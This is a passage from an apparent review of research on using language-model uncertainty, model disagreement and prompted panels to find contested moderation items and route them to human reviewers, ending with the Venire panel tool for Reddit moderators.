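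Researchers have tried four signals. The results in this table are invented, for a comment over which annotators would split six to four:

| Signal | How a system gets it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask a model for a number | 60% |
| Repeated sampling | Ask one model the same question ten times | "Toxic" eight times, "not toxic" twice |
| Different models | Ask several models the same question | Nine of 13 answer "toxic" |
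| Prompted perspectives | Tell copies of one model to judge from different viewpoints | Three copies remove the comment, two keep it |

A model's stated probability can refer directly to disagreement among people. The other signals measure how much models' answers vary, and that variation may have different causes.

### How sure a model is of its own answer

As Ni and colleagues point out, a model can be fully confident in a label that 40% of annotators reject.

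Wawer and Chudziak asked a language model whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 social media posts, and how confident it was. They then tested whether low confidence identified the quarter of posts with the most disagreement among human annotators. The AUROC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The confidence of ordinary classifiers is also a weak guide. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained classifiers on three kinds of text and compared the entropy of their outputs with the entropy of the annotators' labels. The correlations were:

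| Training | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, one classifier | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Majority labels, average of five classifiers | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Label distributions, one classifier | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Averaging five classifiers with different random starting settings helped, but it took five training runs and still did worse than one classifier trained on the divided votes. In a test on emotions, the averaged classifiers detected contested items with an AUROC of 0.61. Most items had only three to six annotators, so noise in the human labels lowers all these figures, but it can't explain the differences between the rows because every row uses the same test items. Yadav's audit of a commercial moderation model, described in the next section, also found that the model's confidence didn't reflect disagreement.

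### Asking how people would split

Ni and colleagues asked models directly what share of annotators would choose a label. Their five datasets covered hate speech, three yes/no questions about the emotions in Reddit comments, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. The prompts included the annotation guidelines and told the models to consider why people might disagree.

The experiment tested 60 setups, combining five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without five worked examples, and two ways of obtaining a distribution. In half the setups, the model stated the share of annotators who would choose each label. In the other half, the researchers asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted its answers.

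Stating the share worked much better than counting repeated answers, giving the higher correlation with the variance of the human labels in 95% of matched comparisons. Counting was better only for predicting the majority label.

The wording of the question probably explains part of this result. A model that correctly predicts that 60% of people would choose "toxic" should name "toxic" as the most likely label every time. Its ten identical answers would then look like unanimity, so a better model could reveal less about how people split.

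The three kinds of reasoning were:

- a chat model that answered immediately
- the same chat model with a prompt to reason step by step first
- a model that its developers had trained to reason on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code.

Ni and colleagues compared models trained on verifiable problems with chat models on items where a third to a half of annotators were in the minority. The models trained on verifiable problems estimated the minority's share more accurately in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer didn't reliably improve their estimates. Step-by-step prompting improved the chat models' estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning on 40 items and found that the model trained on verifiable problems mostly assumed all annotators would apply the guidelines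 in the same way, while the chat model more often considered people's different backgrounds.

However, this test mainly rewards models for predicting an even split. Because the minority share was always at least a third, a system that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Without worked examples, the average errors on the five datasets were:

- 22 to 29 points for chat models that answered immediately
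- 19 to 24 points for chat models that reasoned step by step
- 22 to 26 points for models trained on verifiable problems.

All of them did worse than giving every item the same answer. On four of the five datasets, the models trained on verifiable problems also beat the chat models that answered immediately. On random samples of 1,000 items, which are more like a review queue, their estimates correlated with human variance about as well as the chat models' estimates did. A platform that only wants to rank its queue therefore has little reason to avoid them.

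### Prompted models against trained ones

Ni and colleagues also trained two small encoders on thousands of items with several labels each. The table compares the better encoder with the best language model that stated a share:

| Dataset | Correlation with human variance: encoder | Language model | Error on divided items: encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
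| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The encoders ranked items better on every dataset except chatbot preferences, where they learned almost nothing about which items were contested. Their low error on the divided preference items is weak evidence of skill, since predicting about 50% for every item would achieve it. Reward models and language-model judges, covered in a later section, have the same difficulty with preferences.

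The comparison favors the language models in one respect, because each of their figures is the best of 30 setups, chosen after the results were known. A platform without labeled data could not know which setup to choose. Worked examples, for instance, improved predictions on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot preferences. Larger models generally did better, although size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might narrow the gap. Still, a correlation of 0.46 on hate speech without any training on annotators' divided votes is useful for a platform that has no such data.

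### Asking the same model repeatedly

Repeated sampling depends on a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Suppose that a model answers in one word and gives "toxic" a probability of p. At temperature T, it chooses "toxic" with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, this is p itself. At 0.7, the setting Ni and colleagues used for chat models, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.64 and 0.9 becomes 0.96. Lower temperatures therefore hide some of the model's uncertainty and higher ones reveal more of it, but neither measures how people would actually answer.

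Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated sampling on 2,000 Reddit comments in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. Three to five people had labeled each comment with any of 28 emotions. The researchers asked four language models about each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The entropy of the models' answers correlated with the entropy of the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24. A small model trained on this collection reached a correlation of 0.47.

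Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the correlation from 0.11 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B, an open model, but made no difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The correlations were above 0 even at the lowest temperature, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. This is possible because the prompt allowed several emotions per answer, so even identical answers could be spread over several labels.

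The models were better at predicting how many annotators would see an emotion when the text named it. The correlation between the models' and annotators' rates was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which often comes with the word "thank", and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, which readers have to infer.

The trained model's lead may be exaggerated. Inoshita and colleagues drew their comments from the whole collection, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Having so few annotators per comment also adds noise, which lowers the language models' correlations.

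Nakamura and colleagues tried repeated sampling on political texts, running seven open models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1. They checked whether a model changed its answer more often when three human coders had split. The results depended on the model:

| Model | Answer changed when coders agreed | Answer changed when coders split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% |
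| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 2% |

Only the first three differences were statistically significant. Even with Qwen2.5 14B, looking for changed answers would find few of the contested texts, because the model gave the same answer all ten times on 94% of them.

Rewording the prompt worked for more models. Nakamura and colleagues wrote 64 versions of each prompt by adding or removing parts such as the definition of the topic. All seven models except Mistral 7B gave significantly more varied answers to texts on which the coders disagreed. This method requires 64 calls per text, though a platform could try fewer versions.

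### Asking different models

The strongest evidence that machine disagreement tracks human disagreement comes from comparing different models. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models from six developers classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. One task, for example, was to decide whether a campaign message attacked the opponent. The three researchers labeled the same texts under the same instructions, without discussing them. The chance that two of the models differed was, on average:

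| Tasks | Coders agreed | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement among coders | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower agreement among coders | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models also disagreed more often on texts that divided other people. For two tasks, Nakamura and colleagues asked subject experts to label the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they disagreed most. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% of the time on the second. The gap would be smaller for typical texts, since the experts labeled only the extremes. In another study, with its own instructions and four original coders, the chance that two models disagreed was 0.16 on texts where most of those coders agreed and 0.30 on texts where the coders split evenly.

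He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among language models to choose which items experts should label. Six models labeled 6,595 tutor remarks using 30 categories of teaching move, such as giving a hint. Two experts then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, and another model used the explanations to rewrite the labeling instructions. With the new instructions, language models matched the experts' agreed labels on 64.9% of test items, compared with 57.8% under instructions the experts had developed over six months.

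Each expert spent only about three hours on this, but both knew the categories well because they had already finished the six-month project. He and colleagues also didn't test whether explanations of randomly chosen remarks would have helped as much. The experiment does suggest that asking reviewers to explain escalated items, rather than only give a verdict on each, can improve a rule for many later cases.

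Models can also disagree because some are weak. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model on a small sample and excluding those that agree with people much less than people agree with one another. Models trained on similar text may also all give the same answer to a comment that divides people, and this failure is harder to detect.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue that models do share such blind spots. In most of their comparisons, four models from two developers were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa in how they judged offensive content. This evidence is weak because the similarity figures barely changed with the model or the dataset, so they may reflect the method more than the models.

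### Giving one model several viewpoints

A panel of different models will not necessarily represent conflicting values. Wawer and Chudziak tried to create such a conflict by giving five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and following the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification.

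One post read "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The copies that prioritized harm and community norms chose to remove it, and those that prioritized free expression and the law to keep it. Both groups' justifications mentioned similar features, such as degrading language and political context. Human annotators also disagreed strongly about the post.

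Wawer and Chudziak measured how similar the five justifications were and sorted the posts into four states. The table gives the number of posts in each state and the average human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Similar justifications | Dissimilar justifications |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five copies agreed | 41 posts, 0.59 | 197 posts, 0.34 |
| Copies split three to two | 127 posts, 0.81 | 635 posts, 0.73 |

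They consider the 127 posts with split votes and similar justifications the best candidates for human review, because the copies seem to have interpreted each post the same way but weighed it differently. Better context or a better model might resolve the other 635 splits.

The four states identified the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement better than the simpler signals did:

| Signal | AUROC |
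|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one copy | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one copy | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the five copies' votes | 0.66 |
| Variety of meanings among ten answers | 0.67 |
| Dissimilarity of the five justifications | 0.68 |
| Four states | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 posts | 0.73 |

The panel nearly matched the trained classifier. With 1,000 posts, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But the classifier learned from the panel's votes, confidence and justifications, not from the posts, so the experiment doesn't show how the panel compares with a text model trained on many human labels. The panel also needed some human labels, since Wawer and Chudziak used another 200 posts to choose the similarity threshold.

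When all five copies had the same prompt instead of different viewpoints, the F1 score for finding the most contested posts fell from 0.59 to 0.50, slightly below the score from dissimilarity alone. The advantage of the four states was similar with two other language models, and seven viewpoints did little better than five.

However, the panel would be awkward to use for escalation. About 250 posts are in the most contested quarter, so a platform that escalated only the 127 candidates would miss at least half of them. Escalating the other 635 splits too would send 76% of all posts to people. The states are also a doubtful basis for automation. Wawer and Chudziak propose automatic decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed much more about those 41 posts than about the 197 on which the copies agreed for different reasons.

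The number of splits also shows how much the prompts determine the vote. A panel with two viewpoints that favor removing a post and two that favor keeping it will often split three to two, whatever people think of the post. He and colleagues found too little disagreement when they gave copies of an older model, GPT-4o, personas based on the doctoral theses of their two experts. The copies disagreed on 110 of 825 remarks, while the experts had disagreed on 336. A platform therefore can't interpret a panel's vote as the share of people who would agree.

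Changing the model may produce more useful variety than changing the persona. In He and colleagues' tests, agreement between labels from the same model under different personas had a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90. For different models with the same persona, kappa was about 0.48 to 0.64. These personas were milder than the ones with opposing priorities in Wawer and Chudziak's panel, so the result might not hold for that panel.

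Wawer and Chudziak asked one copy of the model how confident it was, but they did not ask it what share of people would want the post removed. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that this question would be a stronger alternative to the panel than the confidence question, and it takes one call instead of five.

### Why the findings differ

Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree on the texts that people disagree on, while Inoshita and colleagues found only a weak correspondence. Lai and colleagues tested four small models on hate speech, offensiveness, violence and unacceptable comments, and scored how unusual each prediction was compared with predictions on a separate set of items. The models were generally less certain when annotators disagreed more, but this relationship was weak on some datasets. When the models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger ones were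 more confident than the smaller ones.

Some of those labels may reflect views that people hold but the sampled annotators did not. If 10% of people would choose a label, there is a 53% chance that none of six annotators will choose it, but only a 3% chance that none of 32 will. Three of the datasets had about six annotators per item. The fourth had about 32, and the models chose the fewest labels that lacked human support on that dataset. Their uncertainty also tracked disagreement best there.

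The choice of signal explains part of the difference between the studies. The clearest evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, which used the same texts and coders for both signals. Disagreement among 13 models rose sharply where people disagreed, while repeated sampling worked for only three of seven models. Inoshita and colleagues relied on repeated sampling, the less dependable signal.

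The studies also used different measures. Nakamura and colleagues compared averages for two groups of texts, and these can differ widely even when there are many errors on individual texts. Inoshita and colleagues reported a correlation across individual comments, which is a stricter test. But the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference in results. The chance that two models differ on a yes/no question can't exceed 0.5. Given this limit and the averages above, the correlation between that chance and a split among the coders must be at least about 0.33, which is still higher than the 0.20 to 0.24 for emotions.

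The remaining gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. The political texts came with written rules and two possible answers, so many splits arose because a rule didn't clearly cover a text. Models applying the same rule can have the same difficulty. Emotion labels depend more on how a reader perceives a comment, and judgments of offensiveness depend on values and experience, which may not show in the text. Model disagreement should therefore be more useful for finding unclear rules than conflicts of values, although no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

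Model size is a less convincing explanation. Lai and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently. But in the emotion study, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tracked human disagreement no better than two open 8-billion-parameter models. The strongest models in these comparisons date from the first half of 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do.

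A platform can't tell in advance which signal will work on its own rules and users, so it still needs some items that several people have labeled. A few hundred are enough for a rough check. With 200 items, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.42. That would be enough to show that the signal isn't useless, but might not be enough to tell whether it is weak or good.

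## Simulated review queues in content moderation

A platform with labeled comments can also use them to test a review rule before moderators depend on it. A model scores each old comment, the rule picks the ones that would go to a person, and the stored labels stand in for the reviewer's decisions. Because no one has to review the comments again, researchers can easily compare many rules on the same set.

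### Risk–coverage curves

Escalating more comments leaves the system fewer chances to make mistakes but gives reviewers more work. The *risk–coverage curve* shows this trade-off. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of items the system decides automatically and *selective risk* as the error rate among those items.

Suppose that a model classifies five comments and gets two wrong. In order from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The platform automates the most confident answers first:

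| Coverage | Errors among automated answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that if comments were escalated at random, the expected risk would equal the overall error rate at every level of coverage. The area would then be 0.40. The best possible order puts both errors last and has an area of 0.13.

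Researchers can replace the error rate with another loss, such as the harm from leaving a threat online. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected risk when coverage is picked at random. But a platform with enough moderators to review 2% of its comments always operates at 98% coverage, and the signal with the smaller area may not perform better there.

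### Uncertain comments or toxic-looking ones

An early replay comes from Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained versions of BERT, a small language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. A simulated moderator, who was always right, reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. With p as the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, they compared two ways to fill the queue:

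- Toxicity: send the comments with the highest p, a common practice.
- Uncertainty: send the comments with the highest p(1 − p), which are those with p closest to 0.5.

Ranking comments by uncertainty gave the combined system a higher AUROC at every review capacity tested. The gain was only about 0.01, but on the Wikipedia comments it was larger than the gain from any change to the model. A comment with a predicted toxicity probability of 0.99 is almost certainly toxic, so a perfect moderator would usually confirm the model's decision.

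Kivlichan and colleagues also measured *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed comments that the model had classified wrongly. It determines how much a perfect moderator adds:

accuracy with review = accuracy alone + share reviewed × review efficiency

If a model is right on 92% of comments and moderators review 10% of them with an efficiency of 40%, accuracy rises to 96%. With the standard training method, the toxicity ranking became more efficient than the uncertainty ranking on the news comments once moderators could review about 2% of them. The model called harmless comments toxic more often than it missed toxic ones, so working down the toxicity ranking eventually turned up many false alarms. By the formula, the toxicity ranking then gives higher accuracy too, even though the combined AUROC was still higher with the uncertainty ranking.

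The formula also shows how much depends on the perfect moderator. If moderators depart from the reference label on a share e of the comments they review, the gain becomes

share reviewed × (review efficiency − e)

If e is 30%, the gain in the example falls from four percentage points to one, and if e is 40%, it disappears. A lone reviewer would disagree with the majority label 40% of the time on comments that split people six to four, and a queue of uncertain comments may contain many of these.

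### Bounds on toxicity and disagreement

A score of p(1 − p) can't separate comments that confuse the model from comments that divide people. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, therefore predict toxicity and disagreement separately, with one network. They used comments from Civil Comments that at least ten people had rated. If a is the share who called a comment toxic, its disagreement score is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, which is 0.8 for a six-to-four vote and 1 for an even split. The system handles a new comment in five steps:

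1. A small language model converts the comment into numbers. From these, one output predicts the majority label and another predicts the disagreement score.
2. *Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to each prediction. The method checks the model's errors on a separate set of labeled comments and makes the margins wide enough to include the truth 90% of the time.
3. For toxicity, this produces a set of plausible labels. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the comment goes to a moderator.
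4. For disagreement, it produces an interval. Moderators choose a threshold, and the comment goes to them if the top of the interval exceeds it.
5. The system decides the remaining comments automatically.

The simplest version uses the same margin for every comment, roughly 0.32 in each direction. If the model predicts a disagreement score of 0.55, the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.87. When comments go to a moderator if the top of their interval is above 0.8, this one is reviewed, as is every comment with a predicted score above 0.48. A fixed margin therefore has the same effect as a lower threshold, and it doesn't change which comments come first. The 90% guarantee also holds only on average, over comments similar to those in the calibration set, and an interval that covers almost two thirds of the scale gives little information about any one comment.

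Training one network to predict both toxicity and annotator disagreement worked slightly better than training two. The F1 score for toxicity rose from 71.6 to at most 72.5, and the average error in the disagreement score fell from 0.169 to 0.166. Using the disagreement output to choose what to flag made more difference, because those flags had a correlation of about 0.46 with annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.26 for flags based only on the classifier's uncertainty.

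The flags were still not very selective. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the threshold to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, the fixed-margin version also flagged about 56% of the unambiguous ones. Adjusting the margin to each comment's expected error raised that share to about 65%. Another version caught 95% of ambiguous comments and flagged only 43% of the rest, but its intervals contained the true score 79% of the time, below the 90% target.

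No moderator chose a threshold in these experiments, so they don't show whether moderators could set one well. The workload on ordinary traffic could also be very different, since 39% of the selected comments were toxic, compared with 8% of the full collection. Among comments that the system flagged because its toxicity prediction was uncertain, review efficiency was at most about 42%. If moderators disagreed with the majority label on 40% of those comments, reviewing them would hardly improve accuracy.

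### Finding contested comments and reducing cost

Yadav tested whether the same signal can be used to find comments that divide people and to reduce the cost of automatic decisions. Yadav audited a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. Most of them came from a sample that deliberately overrepresented comments with divided votes.

The model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. The main question was whether the comment was toxic. Six were about particular kinds of toxicity: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The last three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. The vendor charges only for input, so the extra questions added almost nothing to the study's total cost of $3.80.

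Yadav compared two signals for escalation:

- Low confidence: how close the answer to the main question, p, is to 0.5, calculated as 1 − |2p − 1|.
- Sub-question uncertainty: the average entropy of the answers to the six questions about kinds of toxicity.

Yadav calls the second signal "decomposition-spread", but it is high when several answers are close to 0.5, not when the answers differ from one another. Suppose the model gives an insulting comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, so the first signal is only 0.08. If the six other answers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, their average entropy is 0.64 bits, which suggests a much less clear case.

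To measure disagreement, Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the highest entropy among raters as contested. The cost curve uses the same costs as before: 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review. The "oracle" in the table is an ideal ranking that no real system could produce:

| Signal | AUROC for contested comments (higher is better) | Area under the cost curve (lower is better) |
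|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.457 | 0.504 |
| Sub-question uncertainty | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Oracle | – | 0.417 |

The sub-questions were much better than low confidence at finding contested comments, which low confidence found no better than chance. But the sub-questions barely reduced cost. Low confidence reduced it more, but closed only about a third of the gap between the random order and the oracle, so Yadav's description of it as close to the oracle is generous.

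### Why low confidence reduced cost

The model greatly overestimates toxicity, which explains both results for confidence. In a random sample of comments, only 49% of raters on average called a comment toxic when the model gave it a probability of about 0.97. The model's confidence is therefore high for many comments that split raters evenly.

The model is least confident at an output of 0.5, which corresponds to only about 24% of raters. With Yadav's costs, automatic decisions have the highest cost at one rater in six (about 17%), so the comments with the lowest confidence happen to be close to those with the highest cost.

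Yadav confirmed this by recalibrating the outputs to match the raters' shares and then trying other rankings:

| Escalate first | Area under the cost curve |
|---|---|
| Original output closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated output closest to 1/6 | 0.504 |
| Highest decision risk, from recalibrated outputs | 0.505 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated output closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |

Once the outputs were better calibrated, escalating the most uncertain comments was slightly worse than escalating at random. Escalating by decision risk worked as well as escalating by the original confidence, and it didn't rely on a coincidence that could fail with another model or other costs. Yadav therefore recommends decision risk to platforms that can recalibrate their models.

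Yadav also tried 15 combinations of costs, pairing five ratios between the costs of the two kinds of error with three review costs. Low confidence beat the sub-questions in 12 of them. These amount to only five separate tests, because both signals escalate the same number of comments at any given coverage, so the review cost can't change which one wins. Low confidence won at four of the five ratios. The sub-questions won when leaving up a toxic comment cost only twice as much as removing a harmless one. At that ratio, the comments with the highest error costs are those that a third of raters call toxic, which are more contested.

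### Where the sub-questions stop helping

The content of the sub-questions contributed more to the gain than their number. The three about sarcasm, coded language and targets together reached an AUROC of only 0.52, while every set of three from the other six scored at least 0.669. Used one at a time, those six averaged 0.656, about two thirds of the way from 0.457 to 0.750.

Yadav's audit reports how recalibration affects cost, but not how well the recalibrated main answer finds contested comments. That answer might do well by itself, because recalibration corrects its overstatement of toxicity. A simple word-count classifier trained on majority labels reached 0.70 using its own confidence, so the sub-questions' lead over a reasonable alternative is much smaller than their lead over the uncorrected model.

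Models built to detect toxicity didn't need the sub-questions at all. Yadav compared several models on 435 comments, including Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and Detoxify, an open one:

| Model | AUROC from low confidence | AUROC from sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 |
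| Perspective | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The last two models had an unfair advantage because their training data included Civil Comments, possibly including the test comments. The Wikipedia version of Detoxify is a fairer comparison, and its confidence still tracked disagreement better than the audited model's sub-questions did. On these 435 comments, the sub-questions raised the audited model's AUROC by only 0.045, compared with 0.293 on the full set. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 at this sample size, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

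The sub-questions also failed on 7,599 items from another corpus, Measuring Hate Speech, with an AUROC of 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions copying the categories of Civil Comments, which don't match what people disagree about in hate speech. This is plausible, but Yadav didn't test questions written for hate speech. Disagreement in that corpus is at least partly predictable, since Wawer and Chudziak reached 0.72 on a sample of it with their panel of five prompted viewpoints.

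### Predicting a language model's errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, escalate items on which a language model is likely to be wrong, whether or not people would disagree about them. The language model is asked whether an item breaks a rule and answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A small linear model then estimates the chance that the answer is right. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it chose one of the inconclusive answers. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person.

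The two inconclusive answers distinguish missing context from an unclear rule, which a disagreement score can't do. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing context to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear rule to improve the policy. However, they didn't test whether the language model gives the right reason.

On 1,680 texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, the trained predictor ranked errors better than simple rules based on the answer probabilities. This held for all seven language models tested, and with GPT-4o-mini the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, the predictor improved the AUROC for only three of nine models.

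Bachar and colleagues report large savings on the text data. With GPT-4o-mini, the best simple rule escalated 331 items at a total cost of $132, while the trained predictor escalated 148 at a cost of $38. Escalating nothing cost $127. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the error's cost and then subtracts that cost again. A rule that escalated every error and nothing else would therefore have a negative total cost.

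Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. By Chow's rule, escalation saves money only if the language model is wrong on more than 64% of the escalated items. The reported F1 scores and escalation counts imply that GPT-4o-mini was wrong on about 67% of those items, so escalation roughly broke even. For the other six models, the implied error rate was 47% to 63%, so accepting every answer without review would have been cheaper.

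The trained predictor still selected errors much better than the best simple rule, which had a share of about 34% with GPT-4o-mini. Bachar and colleagues used the same formula to choose their thresholds, so escalating fewer items might have produced real savings.

Predicting the language model's errors suits a platform whose reviewers apply a clear policy. It can catch items that confuse the model but not people, such as a greeting in a regional dialect. On contested items, though, an "error" may only mean that the model gave the same label as a minority of annotators.

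### What stored labels leave out

The replays depend on simple assumptions about reviewers. Kivlichan and colleagues assume that the moderator is always right, and Yadav assumes that the reviewer settles each case for a fixed price. Kivlichan and colleagues call for tests with real moderators, and Wawer and Chudziak want a study of decision quality, consistency, workload and review time before anyone relies on their panel. The next section describes Venire, a panel review tool for online communities that its developers have tested both in simulations and with moderators.

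Replaying stored labels also fails to capture how the rest of the queue can affect a person's judgment. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard methods for learning to defer can send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class. They had 226 people classify deferred items in queues with different degrees of imbalance, and report that imbalance can bias people and make their decisions worse. Moderators who see mostly borderline comments might similarly change what they consider toxic, so a rule that looked best in a replay could do worse in use.

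Kivlichan and colleagues rank the whole dataset before choosing the top few percent for review, but a platform has to decide about each comment before it sees later ones. Using a fixed penalty per review also ignores the backlog of comments awaiting review, which Saketos and colleagues include in their model.

Moderation also has goals other than accuracy and cost. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) lists six goals: urgency, workload, moderators' well-being, accuracy, fairness and agreement. A queue of only disputed insults might be efficient in theory but exhausting to review.

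A platform can measure some of these effects after it starts escalating comments. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) argues that the combined accuracy of the model and reviewers doesn't show what deferring changed. If the platform records the model's decision on every escalated comment, it can compare that decision with the reviewer's. For contested comments, it still needs a way to judge which decision was better, such as a ruling by its policy team.

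## Studies with human reviewers and systems in use

On Reddit, volunteer moderators often write a community's rules together but apply them alone. In two audits of large communities, pairs of people who judged the same comment disagreed 13% and 23% of the time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool meant to catch such disagreements without sending every comment to several people.

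Venire adds panels to Reddit's ordinary moderation queue. An annotator-level model predicts how each moderator on the team would vote on a comment and recommends a panel when it predicts a split. Any moderator can start a panel or ignore the recommendation. In a panel, team members vote without seeing one another's votes, and the majority decides. Koshy and colleagues predict individual votes because a moderation log usually holds only one decision per comment, which is too few to predict disagreement directly.

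### What moderators expected

Koshy and colleagues first interviewed eight moderators. Six thought consistent decisions were desirable, and five already asked colleagues for second opinions through channels such as Discord, a chat service. Five thought disagreements were rare, but a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a debating community, pointed out that moderators seldom hear about each other's decisions, so disagreements could go unnoticed.

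Five moderators worried about the extra work. Three worried about delay, since a post may have lost its audience by the time a panel votes. One suggested letting the first decision take effect immediately and using the panel as an appeal. Four doubted that moderators would use panels at all, partly because people may not notice when their own decisions are questionable.

### Which comments benefit from a panel

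The first simulation used the same toxicity comments as Fleisig and colleagues. Each comment had five ratings, which Koshy and colleagues reduced to "toxic" or "not toxic", and they set aside 15% of the comments for testing. One randomly chosen rater acted as the first moderator. If a comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of all five raters.

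Two of the rules for choosing comments gave very different results:

- *Predicted disagreement* sends the comments with the highest disagreement scores to panels.
- *Predicted majority* sends the comments on which the first moderator differs most from the forecast. If the model expects 85% of people to call a comment toxic, the comment gets a priority of 0.85 if the moderator approves it and 0.15 if the moderator removes it.

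With the predicted-majority rule, using panels for just over 30% of comments gave nearly the same consistency as using them for all comments. Selecting comments by disagreement score turned up more split votes than random selection, but it didn't seem to improve consistency.

A calculation from the simulation's voting procedure shows why, assuming that the panel's votes come from different people among the five:

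| Vote among all five | First moderator's side | Consistent without a panel | Consistent with a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | Majority | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | Minority | 0% | 100% |
| 3–2 | Majority | 100% | 83% |
| 3–2 | Minority | 0% | 50% |

A panel can correct a decision only if the first moderator is in the minority. If the first moderator is in the majority, a panel can only do harm, and on three-to-two comments it overturns one in six of these decisions. On average, a panel adds 20 percentage points of consistency on four-to-one comments but only 10 on three-to-two comments, even though three-to-two comments get higher priority under the disagreement score.

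The better rule needs a person's decision first, so it helps a team choose which decisions to check, but not which comments a person should see in the first place. It also saves labor. Each panel adds one or two votes, so panels on 30% of comments add 0.3 to 0.6 votes per comment, compared with one or two if every comment gets a panel.

### A test with a community's own rule

The second simulation was closer to real moderation. Koshy and colleagues hired 34 crowdworkers to apply r/ChangeMyView's ban on rudeness and hostility toward other users, and gave them guidelines and practice questions. To imitate a moderation log, the researchers had only one worker label each of the 3,280 training comments. About ten workers labeled each of the 200 test comments.

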